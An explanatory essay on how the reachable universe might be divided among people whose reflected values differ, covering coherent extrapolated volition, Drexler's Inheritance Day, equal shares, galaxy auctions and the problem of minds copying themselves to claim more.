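# Dividing the reachable universe among people whose considered values differ

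## What there is to divide, and why anyone would divide it

A civilization that began on Earth and kept spreading could one day have billions of galaxies to use. What it ought to do with them depends on what people value, and people value different things. Some of those differences come from ignorance or haste and would go away with better information and more thought, but others might remain. People who still disagree could look for a single plan that everyone can tolerate, or they could divide the reachable universe into shares and let each person decide how one share is used. The reachable universe is all the matter and energy that such a civilization could ever get to and use.

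Philosophers and economists have long argued about how to divide land and goods fairly, and much of their work also applies to the reachable universe. But there is far more to divide here, enough that some people would run out of uses for it. The relevant wishes are also the ones people would have after long reflection, which nobody has yet.

### Acting on what people would want

The best-known proposal for using such wishes is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which asks what goal to give an AI so capable that its goal would shape the whole human future. It starts with a simple example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but fail to help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A person's extrapolated volition takes this idea much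 further, to what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wished to be. The last condition matters when people dislike their own motives. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone alive. The AI starts with a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the job needs. It predicts how that person's wishes would change if they knew more, thought more and spent more years growing up alongside everybody else. It also tracks how far to trust the prediction. Yudkowsky gives three rough measures: spread (how unpredictable the wish is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now).

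The AI then acts on what the extrapolated volitions agree about, taking into account how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less consensus than steering everyone toward one particular future.

CEV does rather little when volitions conflict. Opposed wishes weaken each other's influence on the AI's actions. Where people's future choices are too hard to predict, the AI leaves the options open and waits for them to choose. If the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky would first allow a small search, trying a different depth of extrapolation or order of steps, but he accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent.

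Eliezer Yudkowsky declared his essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV) obsolete two days after writing it. He said he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a nice place to live. He meant CEV to be the procedure, and it might well begin by replacing itself with something else.

Yudkowsky also considered the alternative of an AI that gives every individual their own wish. He thought it could work as a final arrangement but would be a mistake as a starting point, because a collective process can decide to hand everything over to individuals, but a world of separate individual wishes has no way to switch to a collective process. Any error the programmers made in drawing the boundaries would therefore last forever. This is a good reason to be careful about who sets up a division and when, but a weaker reason against dividing at all, since humanity's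 extrapolated volition might choose to divide.

### A disagreement that thinking may not fix

Whether extrapolated volitions would converge is an open question, and LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists possible non-convergence among the proposal's main problems. Even well-meaning, well-informed people might not converge. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run effects of AI, describes two people who reflect until both are classical utilitarians. They agree that what matters is the total amount of wellbeing, understood as pleasant experience, but they still have to decide which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or other physical structure produce them most efficiently. The range of possible experiences is enormous, and nobody has had most of them. If no fact beyond people's own preferences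 settles which are best, there is little reason to expect the two to choose the same one, and each could see most of the other's finished universe as waste.

Now suppose one plan has to cover the whole universe. If it fills the universe with the first person's favourite experience, the second gets almost nothing. An experience halfway between their favourites might be worth little to either, because an experience close to someone's favourite may be worth hardly more to them than one far from it. If they split the universe's matter evenly, each gets half of their best possible outcome.

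Some pairs can do much better than half. Forethought imagines a large group with fairly ordinary ideas of a good society and a smaller group of utilitarians who want as much wellbeing as possible. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy. Both end up very close to the best future they can imagine, without either having to persuade the other.

Sometimes, though, combining what people value is better than dividing the resources. If one person cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, a society of beings who are both blissful and wise might give each of them nearly everything they want from the same resources. If it gives each person 80 per cent of what they could have had from the whole universe, both do better than they would with half the universe each. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. People who own separate shares can still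 produce one by pooling them, and anyone who would lose by this can decline. No hybrid good is possible for two people who worship rival gods and agree that no act of worship serves both.

If a thousand people could each make use of everything, an equal split would give each of them a thousandth of it, while a blend that gave each just 1 per cent of their ideal would be ten times better. So the case for dividing is strongest where people's wishes take few resources to satisfy or cannot be combined. Elsewhere, it depends heavily on owners being able to find each other and make deals.

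### Twenty billion galaxies

The expansion of space is accelerating, so some galaxies are too far away for light sent today ever to reach them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts the limit at galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light years away. Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies visible from Earth are within that distance. Ord multiplies the volume within that distance by a recent estimate of galaxy density to get about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the estimate is uncertain. Together they contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

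Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive would give each person about 2.4 galaxies, or between 120 billion and 12 trillion stars.

This figure is an uncertain upper limit. It assumes travel at almost the speed of light. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships travelling at a tenth of that speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about one galaxy for every 400 people. The figure also assumes the standard model of cosmology, and the limits would be quite different if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. The total shrinks slightly every year. Galaxies are also a crude unit because they vary enormously in size, and Ord notes that about 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, neither of which anyone knows how to use.

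Galaxies also differ in position, which may matter as much to a division as their total number. A ship that travels more than halfway to the limit can never return, and no message it sends from there will reach home. Only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for a return trip, or one for every four people. Galaxies are therefore scarce for people who want to stay in touch with Earth, but not for those happy to leave for good.

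The choice of rule changes people's shares even more than the physics does. In *If the stars were given out today*, a short web essay, the same 20 billion galaxies are divided in proportion to people's present wealth, at about 4.4 million stars per dollar. People worth less than $10,000, who are about 40 per cent of the population, get on average 3 per cent of a Milky Way each. The 26 people worth more than $50 billion get around 5 million Milky Ways each. According to the essay, it is hard to imagine anyone's appetite going unsatisfied with this many stars, since even 3 per cent of the Milky Way is some 3 billion stars.

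### Five people with different appetites

That is true of some appetites. Suppose Ben wants a long, good life for himself and his family, and one galaxy gives him 90 points out of a possible 100. A second brings him to 99 and a third to 99.9. (In symbols, x galaxies give him 100 × (1 − 10^−x) points.) Ben's value is satiable, meaning that it grows more and more slowly as resources are added. In his case it never passes 100.

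Ana wants as many flourishing lives as possible. If one galaxy is worth 50 points to her, two are worth 100 and four are worth 200. Her value is linear, which means it doubles when her resources double and has no upper limit. The points only measure how well each person does by their own values, so Ana and Ben don't have to accept that her 200 is twice as good as his 99.9.

Dan's value is also linear, but he wants galaxies near other people, and the tenth of these is worth as much to him as the first. Chloe wants wilderness, meaning galaxies far from anyone that stay as they are. Eve wants there to be no suffering anywhere, including in other people's shares. Unlike the other four, she cares about almost nothing that depends on the size of her own share.

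People with linear preferences aren't necessarily generous. As Forethought points out, they might collect galaxies the way others collect coins, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Bens may also be rarer than they look, because someone who seems content with one galaxy may find uses for more once he owns them. Most people have a mixture of wants, and a person who becomes unimaginably rich quickly satisfies the ones that have a limit, then spends the rest on whichever wants take the most to satisfy.

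How much a division can achieve depends on the mix of appetites. Suppose Ana and Ben share ten galaxies. If they take five each, Ben has 99.999 points and Ana has 250. If Ben takes two and Ana eight, he still has 99 and she has 400. Ana and Dan have no such easy bargain, because whoever goes without a galaxy that both can use loses its full value.

Moving those three galaxies from Ben to Ana is not a Pareto improvement, because Ben loses a point. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off by their own values and no one worse off by theirs. Trades over location fit this definition more easily. Say that Chloe holds one nearby galaxy and one remote one, and Ana holds two remote ones. Ana does not mind where her galaxies are, so she swaps one of them for Chloe's nearby galaxy. Ana still has two galaxies and 100 points, and Chloe now has two wildernesses instead of one.

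"No one" includes people outside the trade. If Ana's settlers would suffer more in the nearby galaxy than in the remote one, the swap makes Eve worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement even though both owners are happy with it.

### What a designer has to decide

Anyone dividing the universe among these five people, or among eight billion, must decide who has a claim. Yudkowsky would begin with the people now alive and let the majority of their extrapolated selves decide whether to include chimpanzees. Infants worried him more. An AI that followed only an infant's own extrapolated wishes might never let it grow into a human adult, because the idea that it should comes from its parents. It is harder still to decide whether people who do not exist yet have a claim, and Ana's whole plan is to create such people.

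The designer next has to choose a rule for dividing the galaxies. It could give everyone an equal number of galaxies or an equal budget to bid with, or it could let the parties bargain under some formula. Bargaining needs a fallback in case talks fail, and Forethought observes that the result depends a great deal on that fallback and on who holds power at the time. If failure means that galaxies go to whoever reaches them first, a person with the fastest ships has little reason to settle for 2.4 galaxies. The designer therefore has to specify whether galaxies that someone seized before the agreement count as theirs.

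Any division also needs a way to handle threats. In Forethought's example, a person with no interest in animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Eve is the natural target for such a threat, and she might give up her entire share to prevent the mistreatment.

The last question is what owners may not do on their own property. Yudkowsky feared that a selfish majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by allowing it. A designer can forbid that, but the power to forbid also lets a majority ban things that it merely has no use for and a minority treasures. Forethought raises this danger about majority rule. Chloe would have cause to worry, because Ana sees an empty galaxy as a place where billions of people could have lived.

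## Giving every person an equal share

The simplest way to divide the reachable universe is to give everyone the same amount. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, explained how this might work in the notes to *Engines of Creation* (1986). Finney (2001) quoted the full passage in *Re: Land rights*, a message to an online mailing list.

Drexler began by ruling out first come, first served, where people own whatever they are first to use, as homesteaders once did with farmland. In space, someone could release a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself, and let it rework every object it reached. Its owner could then claim everything because they had started early.

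Drexler also ruled out dividing everything equally and then redividing it forever to keep shares equal. A group that kept having many children would gain another claim with each child, at the expense of groups that had few. Suppose 1 per cent of people double their numbers every 25 years while the rest of the population stays constant. After seven doublings, or 175 years, the growing group makes up more than half of humanity, and after ten it makes up 91 per cent. Drexler expected redivision to reduce everyone to the lowest standard of living at which some group could still reproduce.

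His own proposal was a single division, on a day he called Inheritance Day, that would make each living person the permanent owner of an equal share of everything in space that nobody yet owned. Owners could keep their shares, sell them or pass them on. People born later would have to rely on what their parents or other owners gave them.

Drexler suggested 12 April 2011, fifty years after Yuri Gagarin made the first human spaceflight and thirty years after the space shuttle first flew. He wanted a date that didn't belong to only one of the two superpowers. He was drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had observed that people trying to coordinate often settle on whichever option stands out to all of them. Drexler thought equal division stood out in this way, and that a memorable date would too.

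The day passed without a distribution. About a quarter of the people now alive were born after it, so under the original terms they would have no share of their own.

### Something to trade when work is worthless

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revived Inheritance Day for a different reason in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They expect human work to lose most or all of its value once AI surpasses people at every intellectual task. The same AI would make the economy grow extraordinarily fast, so anyone who owned capital would do very well. But people get what they want from an economy by trading their work or the use of things they own, so anyone who owned nothing would have little or nothing to trade.

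Nobody owns any galaxies yet, so handing them out would avoid the resistance a government would face if it took capital from its present owners and gave it to everyone else. It would also avoid a homesteading race, in which rivals would waste large amounts of resources trying to get there first without making the galaxies any more useful.

Because nobody has managed such wealth before, Peterson and colleagues would treat people somewhat like young heirs. Each person could trade part of their share immediately, and a trust would release the rest gradually.

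The distribution takes no one's property, but it takes away the prospects of whoever would have won the race. The plan needs property rights to last. *Dos Capital* lists what would have to be true for AI to concentrate wealth until a few investors owned galaxies. The conditions include humans remaining the main owners of capital and everyone respecting property claims indefinitely, however large they grow. Inheritance Day is meant to prevent that concentration, yet it relies on both of those conditions too. Finney doubted that owners on Earth could enforce their deeds at all.

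Peterson and colleagues also appeal to the Coase theorem from economics. It holds that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will lead to an efficient use of resources whoever owned them at the start. This is a reason to have clear owners, but it doesn't support equal shares. Finney remarked that by that reasoning the Pope might as well divide everything up. An efficient outcome can also leave most people with very little, so the case for equal shares has to rest on something else.

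### Nobody made the galaxies

One answer starts from how people come to own things. According to an argument in *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, people own what they make only if they had a right to both the labour and the materials that went into it. This explains why slave-owners have no right to what their slaves produce. The materials may have changed owners many times, but they originally came from nature, so any theory of property needs a rule for things that nobody made.

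Libertarians disagree about when people may claim natural resources. Right-libertarians, such as Robert Nozick, hold that these resources start out unowned and that people may usually take them without asking anyone or paying much for them. Left-libertarians, such as Hillel Steiner, agree that people own their bodies and labour, but they think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, which limits what any one person may take.

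On Earth, equal claims to resources conflict with claims that people have acquired over centuries by building, buying and inheriting. No one has acquired a claim to a distant galaxy in any of these ways, and it is hard to think of anything one person has done that would entitle them to a larger share of it than another.

People could also have equal claims without separate shares, by owning the whole universe jointly and requiring everyone's consent for each use. Chloe could then keep every galaxy wild by refusing, and Eve could block any settlement that might lead to suffering. With eight billion people holding vetoes, probably no use would ever be approved. Separate shares avoid this deadlock, but they take away Eve's say over nearly all the places she cares about.

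People who build the ships, or who build the AI that designs them, may feel they deserve more than an equal share. A left-libertarian can agree that they deserve payment for the ships. But building a ship doesn't create the stars it flies to, so it is a poor reason for owning those stars. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that sharing the gains from AI fairly is compatible with sizable private returns for developers and investors. Owners who wanted to travel could also pay the builders with part of their shares.

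### Ana's complaint

Ana's objection is harder to answer. An equal split gives everyone 2.4 galaxies, which is worth 120 points to her and 99.6 to Ben. If Ben kept only one galaxy and gave her the rest of his, he would have 90 points and she would have 190. By her values, an equal split means that billions of people are never created so that lives that are already excellent can be slightly better.

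Bostrom and Shulman describe a much more lopsided division. They imagine "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. If these minds received 99.99 per cent of everything and humans received 0.01 per cent, someone who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would consider the result almost perfect. Ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything.

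That second estimate depends on how quickly people's appetites are satisfied. A 0.01 per cent share of the reachable universe is 2 million galaxies, or between 12 million and 1.2 billion stars for each person alive. Ben, described earlier, would get only about a twentieth of a point from it. Someone satisfied by ten thousand times less than Ben would hardly notice the loss. Nobody knows which kind of person would be more common after long reflection.

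Being able to do more with a galaxy by her own values doesn't give Ana a stronger claim to it. Dan would gain just as steadily from more galaxies, and so would someone who wanted endless shrines to himself. If wanting more entitled people to more, they would have a reason to exaggerate what they want, or even to learn to want more. Under an equal rule, Ana can ask Ben for a gift or offer him a trade, but she can't take his galaxy on the grounds that she would use it better.

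A guarantee much smaller than an equal share would be enough to prevent poverty. Bostrom and Shulman see a plausible case for giving everyone at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and a weaker case for giving living humanity about a tenth of the total. A quadrillionth is between one million and 100 million stars, and guaranteeing that much to everyone alive would use less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the total. So wanting everyone to have plenty is not enough to justify dividing everything equally, which requires the stronger idea that everyone has an equal claim.

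### A galaxy or an income

People in need today cannot do much with a galaxy. If it is ten billion light years away, no ship will reach it for at least ten billion years, and until then its owner can only try to sell it. (*Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions that the AI 2040 scenario's supporting material discusses which type of auction to use for such sales.) A share of the income from something closer could help much sooner.

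*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) sketches a scheme in which each person owns an equal slice of the Sun's energy output, one nine-billionth of the total. Anyone whose solar panels collect less than one slice pays nothing. Those who collect more must rent other people's slices. Each owner sets a price, and the state matches the collector with the cheapest slice available. One slice is about 4 × 10^16 watts, roughly two thousand times the power that all of humanity uses now, so rent would make sense only once spacecraft had crowded around the Sun. If a company collected a tenth of the Sun's light much sooner, the cheap energy would benefit everyone, and charging rent might prevent it.

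Harsimony (2022), in *Geogism … In Space!*, proposes a tax instead, based on the nineteenth-century economist Henry George's proposal to tax the value of land. The rate would depend on the resource. People who draw energy from a spinning black hole use up a limited store, so they would pay for each unit. Starlight is lost if nobody catches it, so governments might subsidise its collection. Owners of matter would pay according to the rent its raw elements could fetch, whatever they had built from them. Owners of land and other locations would also pay tax on the rental value. Everyone would receive a dividend from the proceeds.

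These schemes would suit some people better than others. Chloe could set the price of her sunlight so high that nobody would rent it. The tax wouldn't let her block other people's use of space in this way, but she might be able to keep a wilderness cheaply, because Harsimony would mainly tax property near busy centres and trade routes. Dan would pay much more because he wants to live near other people.

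Distance limits what either scheme can deliver. Payments could not get back from galaxies more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe, so people on Earth could draw a continuing income from only the nearest 2 billion of its 20 billion galaxies. Settlers going farther would have to pay before they left. Too high a tax would also slow expansion, and Harsimony warns that some resources would then become permanently unreachable.

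Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* treats who controls the capital as the main difference between proposals of this kind. People might own assets themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them, or a state fund might own the assets and pay out dividends. Someone who only wants to live well might not care which, but Chloe would care a great deal, because no dividend makes up for losing the wilderness. If the universe is divided because people disagree about what should happen in it, they need some control over their shares.

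### Equal in what?

Drexler left the meaning of "equal" to lawyers, and Peterson and colleagues consider defining it an unsolved problem. If everyone gets the same number of galaxies, some people will get giant galaxies and others dwarf galaxies. If everyone gets the same mass, some could end up with little but thin gas. Dividing energy equally would require deciding when to measure it, since stars keep burning fuel while ships travel to them.

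The location of a share also matters. In *If stars were given out today*, where shares depend on wealth, one dollar gets millions of stars across the reachable universe, but a single star in the Milky Way takes about $4,500. Everyone could instead receive about 12 stars in the Milky Way, a quarter of a galaxy close enough for a return trip, and a little over two galaxies beyond that range. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, because all the shares would be alike. But four strangers would have to run each nearby galaxy together, and Dan would own two distant galaxies he didn't want.

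A better division would use the differences between people's values, judging each share by the values of the person who gets it. Ana, for example, doesn't care where her galaxies are or when her settlers arrive, so she loses nothing by taking the farthest ones.

Peterson and colleagues point to the old method in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Suppose Dan and Chloe are dividing four galaxies, two near and two remote. Dan wants only the near ones and Chloe only the remote ones. Dan cuts without knowing what Chloe wants, so he puts one galaxy of each kind in each pile to be sure of getting a near one. Whichever pile Chloe takes, each ends up with one galaxy they want and one they don't. The division is envy-free because neither prefers the other's pile, but both would get twice as much of what they want if they swapped their unwanted galaxies.

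Methods also exist for larger groups, but the best general limit on how many steps they need is far too large to be useful for eight billion people. Poland took a simpler approach when it privatised its state companies. It put company shares into competing investment funds and gave 27 million people vouchers in the funds. A fund holding a broad mixture of galaxies could give everyone an identical voucher. Its managers would then decide what happened in the galaxies, so Chloe would own a share of them all but couldn't keep any of them wild.

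### Who is a person on the day

Drexler's rule includes every human alive on the chosen date. Infants would own galaxies too, though someone else would have to manage them at first. The rule leaves out the dead, whom Bostrom and Shulman think might deserve something, because the living can still carry out their wishes. They consider it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries. By the usual estimates, about 110 billion people have died, so giving them equal shares would cut each share from 2.4 galaxies to about 0.17. They are more confident that the dead should get some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation.

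A deeper disagreement is whether people who don't exist yet are entitled to a share. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, examine what various forms of libertarianism imply for later generations. Steiner's own theory of rights makes it difficult to include them, because it ties having a right to being able to enforce or waive it, which someone who doesn't exist can't do. Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, argues instead that justice entitles everyone, including future generations, to an equitable share of the benefits of the world's natural resources. A designer who agreed couldn't set aside one equal share for each future person, because nobody knows how many there will be, and Ana alone hopes to create billions. But a dividend or a gift from parents might satisfy their claim, since it is a claim to benefits and not necessarily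 to a galaxy.

AIs and digital copies of human minds may also have claims. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or silicon and however they came to exist. A designer who accepts this can't exclude a digital person just for running on a computer. But one AI can run as thousands of instances at once, and it isn't obvious whether they should receive thousands of shares. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights collectively.

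### Nine copies

Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of everything, under a rule that redivides it equally whenever a new mind appears. Ana makes nine digital copies of herself. Each of the eleven minds now gets 1/11, so Ana and her copies hold 10/11. Ben's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/11, though he did nothing. In general, making k copies raises the combined share of Ana and her copies from 1/2 to (k + 1)/(k + 2).

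Ana's personal share has also fallen to 1/11. If she had wanted the galaxies for her own enjoyment, copying herself would have left her worse off. Copying helps her because her copies want what she wants, and she doesn't mind which of them owns a galaxy. Ben could make nine copies too, which would bring each side back to half. Each of the twenty minds would then have only a twentieth. Ana can accept that because her side still controls half, but it is a heavy loss for Ben, who wanted a good life of his own.

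Copying oneself could change the division even among billions of people. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes someone who runs a million copies of themselves, uses the shares the copies receive when the Sun is redivided, and then archives all but one. Together, the person and their copies would get about one nine-thousandth of the Sun instead of one nine-billionth. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either regulate the creation of such minds or change the principle of one person, one vote.

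Dividing only once, on a fixed date, stops people gaining from copies made afterwards but encourages them to make copies beforehand. Drexler anticipated something like this. Under his rule, if anyone found and used a way to speed up human reproduction tenfold before Inheritance Day, the day would immediately move back to 12 April of the previous year. This would exclude the copies, but also more than a hundred million ordinary babies born in the meantime. A ninefold increase would not trigger the rule.

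Another repair is to count a person and all their copies as one person. A reader of *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critique of the AI 2040 plan for space, objected that cloning would easily break the post's proposal for later rounds of distribution. The author suggested this repair in reply. Under it, Ana and her nine copies would share one half, a twentieth each, and Ben would keep the other half. But after a thousand years, one of the copies might be as different from Ana as Ben is, yet still have only a twentieth while he has half.

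Ana could also make new minds that share her values but not her memories, and claim that they aren't copies. The post's author thinks that forcing one's values on offspring could violate their rights, but Bostrom and Shulman say that designing AIs with particular motivations is not generally wrong, so they would disagree about whether Ana had cheated. Enforcing the rule would mean inspecting any computer that could hold a mind. Bostrom and Shulman already favour such monitoring, to protect digital minds from abuse.

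If anyone who creates a mind must give it part of their own share, no one has to decide who is a copy, and Ana can create as many minds as she likes without taking anything from Ben. But the new minds could receive very little. If a family starts with 120 billion stars and doubles its numbers every generation, each member has less than one star after 37 generations. That would take humans about 900 years, but minds that doubled daily would take only 37 days. A minimum gift for each new mind would prevent this, though it would also limit how many lives Ana could create. Even then, some people would start with far more than others because their ancestors had fewer children.

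A designer could also reserve part of the universe for people who come later. The *Contra AI 2040* post suggests giving out, for now, only what lies within 1,000 light years. Future competitions or civic processes would assign the rest in 16.5 million shells, one at a time, each 1,000 light years thick. Later generations could correct mistakes as they went. But ships bound for the farthest galaxies would have to leave almost immediately, long before anyone knew who would own those galaxies. And if later rounds gave each person an equal share, people would have a reason to make copies of themselves before each round.

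## Auctions, markets and whether shares may be sold

When Dan and Chloe cut and chose, each got a galaxy they didn't want, so they needed to swap. Eight billion people can't arrange all their swaps in pairs. In *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described an auction that would let a whole group divide resources at once.

Dworkin imagined the survivors of a shipwreck on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources and little chance of rescue for years. They agree that nobody has a better claim to the island than anyone else and that they should divide it equally. They check the result with what he called the envy test, which a division passes only if nobody prefers someone else's share to their own.

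A division can pass this test and still be bad. Dworkin supposed that the person in charge traded everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gave everyone the same amount. Nobody envies anybody, because the bundles are identical, but a survivor who can't stand eggs or claret can fairly complain that some other mixture would have suited them better. Identical vouchers in a fund of galaxies would pass the test for the same reason, and Chloe would have the same complaint.

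### Money that buys nothing else

Dworkin's solution was an auction. Every survivor starts with the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants for their own sake. The auctioneer lists everything on the island as separate lots, and anyone who wants only part of a lot, such as one corner of a field, can ask for it to be split. The auctioneer names a price for each lot, and people say what they would buy. The price of a lot goes up if several people want it and comes down if nobody does. Once every lot has exactly one buyer, people can still change their bids or ask for new lots, and the auction ends when nobody wants to do either.

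The result passes the envy test because everyone had the same amount to spend, so anyone who preferred another survivor's bundle could have bought it instead. Nobody is left with eggs they don't want, because the bidders choose what goes into the bundles.

This makes people equal in what they can buy, but they may not end up equally satisfied. A survivor who loves what everyone else loves has to pay a lot for it. Dworkin thought this was fair, because the price reflects what others give up when that survivor gets it. By the same reasoning, Ana gets no extra clamshells for having a bigger appetite than Ben.

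In *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* (1974), the economist Hal Varian showed that a market with equal budgets prevents envy and leaves no Pareto improvement, meaning no change that would make someone better off and no one worse off. Everyone spends the same budget on whatever they like best at the going prices, and demand for each good matches the supply. Economists call this outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

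To see why, suppose some other division made Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new bundle must cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it instead of her old one. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their budget, or they could have bought it plus a little more and been better off. This step assumes that everyone can always use a little more of something. The new bundles therefore cost more than all the budgets combined. But they contain the same goods at the same prices as the old bundles, which cost exactly the combined budgets. So no such division exists.

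### Dan and Chloe at the auction

Suppose there are 60 near galaxies and 60 far ones. Dan still prefers company and Chloe still prefers wilderness, but each now values both kinds. Dan values a near galaxy at 2 points and a far one at 1, and Chloe does the reverse. If they split each kind equally, each gets 30 near and 30 far galaxies, a share worth 90 points to them.

Now suppose Dan and Chloe each have 60 tokens that can only buy galaxies. The auctioneer guesses badly at first, pricing near galaxies at 1.5 tokens and far ones at 0.5. At those prices, even Dan gets more points per token from far galaxies, so he and Chloe each ask for 120 of them and nobody asks for a near one. The auctioneer raises the price of far galaxies and lowers the price of near ones until both cost one token. Dan then spends all his tokens on near galaxies and Chloe spends all hers on far ones, which gives each of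 them 120 points. Neither envies the other, because each would get only 60 points from the other's galaxies.

With two bidders, Dan can do better by bluffing. Suppose he bids as if a far galaxy were worth one and a half times as much to him as a near one. Prices settle at 0.8 tokens for near galaxies and 1.2 for far ones. Chloe's tokens buy only 50 far galaxies, and Dan gets the other 10 along with all 60 near ones. That gives him 130 points by his real values, while she gets 100. With billions of bidders, one person's bluff would hardly change prices. An AI that worked out people's extrapolated volitions could also bid honestly for them, though they would have to trust its account of what they want.

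Equal budgets can fail when a good can't be divided. If two people both want the same galaxy more than anything else, both will ask for it at any price within their budgets, and neither can buy it at a higher price. Eric Budish's *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (2011) proposes giving people slightly different budgets and accepting a small mismatch between supply and demand. The Wharton business school has used a version of this method to allocate places on its courses. Selling stars instead of whole galaxies would usually avoid the problem, since even a buyer with an ordinary budget could expect to get billions of stars.

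### Sorting by distance

The same thing could happen among everyone alive. Suppose half of all bidders want only the 2 billion galaxies close enough for a return trip, and the other half value all galaxies equally. With equal budgets, half the money goes to the 2 billion near galaxies and half to the 18 billion far ones, so a near galaxy costs nine times as much. Each bidder who wants only near galaxies gets about half of one, and each of the others gets 4.3 far ones. Both groups do better than they would with identical shares.

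Ana belongs to the second group, so the auction gives her nearly twice an equal share and no one envies her. This partly answers her complaint about equal division. But she gains because other people dislike distance. If everyone were as willing to leave as she is, she would be back to 2.4 galaxies.

Some people hope that the whole future will sort itself this way, which they call a stratified utopia. Everyday values, such as family life and friendship, mostly need resources near Earth and fairly soon. Values that concern totals, such as maximizing total wellbeing, need a great many resources but can use them anywhere and at any time. So the innermost region might hold a world much like ours without extreme poverty or factory farming. People farther out might live for centuries, and those farther still might live as digital minds. The outermost galaxies would be used according to the most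 demanding and unfamiliar values.

Suppose that, by everyday values, having all the near resources is worth 100 and having all the far ones is worth 1, while the demanding values reverse those scores. Splitting each kind of resource equally gives both sides 50.5, and sorting them so that each side gets the kind it prefers gives both sides 100. Dan and Chloe gained only a third from sorting because their preferences were much weaker. Someone who holds both kinds of value, wanting to spend weekends with friends but also wanting there to be as much happiness as possible, could spend part of their budget on each wish. The layers would emerge from the bids without anyone having to plan them.

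The layers might not be so neat, because how far from home people are willing to live has little to do with how strange their values are. Someone with a mechanical body who plans to live forever might still want to live near old friends. A person with a very traditional idea of a good life might want trillions of people to enjoy it, which would take many distant galaxies.

Some places near home also have no substitute. Some religious Jews hope to rebuild the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the al-Aqsa mosque now stands, and many Muslims would regard losing the mosque as a catastrophe. No number of distant galaxies would compensate either side for giving up the site. An auction could identify the highest bidder, but the losers would be unlikely to accept the result as final.

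### Bidding with today's money

Everyone in these auctions has the same budget. Suppose instead that Dan has 108 of the 120 tokens and Chloe has 12. Near galaxies now cost 1⅓ tokens and far ones ⅔. Dan buys all 60 near galaxies and 42 of the far ones, 102 in total, and Chloe buys the remaining 18.

No further trade could help one of them without hurting the other, so the result is still efficient. But it isn't envy-free, because Chloe has 36 points and would have 144 if she owned Dan's galaxies.

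Chloe still does better in the auction than she would if each kind of galaxy were split in proportion to money. That split would give Dan 54 galaxies of each kind, worth 162 points, and Chloe 6 of each, worth 18. The auction also gives Dan 162 points, but it gives Chloe 36. She gets all the benefit of sorting because the prices follow Dan's tastes, which makes the galaxies she wants cheap. People with little money and unusual tastes can therefore gain from a market, though Chloe would have had 120 points with an equal budget.

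If an auction of 20 billion galaxies accepted ordinary money and people spent all the world's assets, worth roughly $500 trillion, the average price would be $25,000 per galaxy. If they spent only the roughly $260 trillion that is readily investable, it would be $13,000. Someone with average wealth, about $60,000, could buy 2.4 galaxies at the higher price, which is an equal share.

Buying every galaxy at $25,000 each would take all the world's assets. People would want to keep something for life on Earth, so that price is a ceiling. There may also be a political floor. If buyers got every galaxy for 1 per cent of the world's assets, or $250 each, a government a thousand years later might cancel the sales as plainly unfair or shoot down the buyers' probes. On this reasoning, an average galaxy would cost between $250 and $25,000. Nearby ones would cost more, especially if many buyers wanted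 to stay in touch with Earth.

The low end might not last because wealth is so unevenly distributed. According to *If the stars were given out today*, the 26 people worth more than $50 billion together own about $2.7 trillion, or 0.6 per cent of the world's wealth. At $250 a galaxy, that would buy more than half of the reachable universe if nobody outbid them. Even if everyone bid all their wealth, the richest 1.5 per cent of the population would get nearly half of the galaxies.

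Actual bids would follow wealth less closely, because Ana would spend all she had while Ben would stop after a galaxy or two. If most billionaires were like Ben, they would leave plenty for others, but even a few like Ana could buy most of the cheap galaxies.

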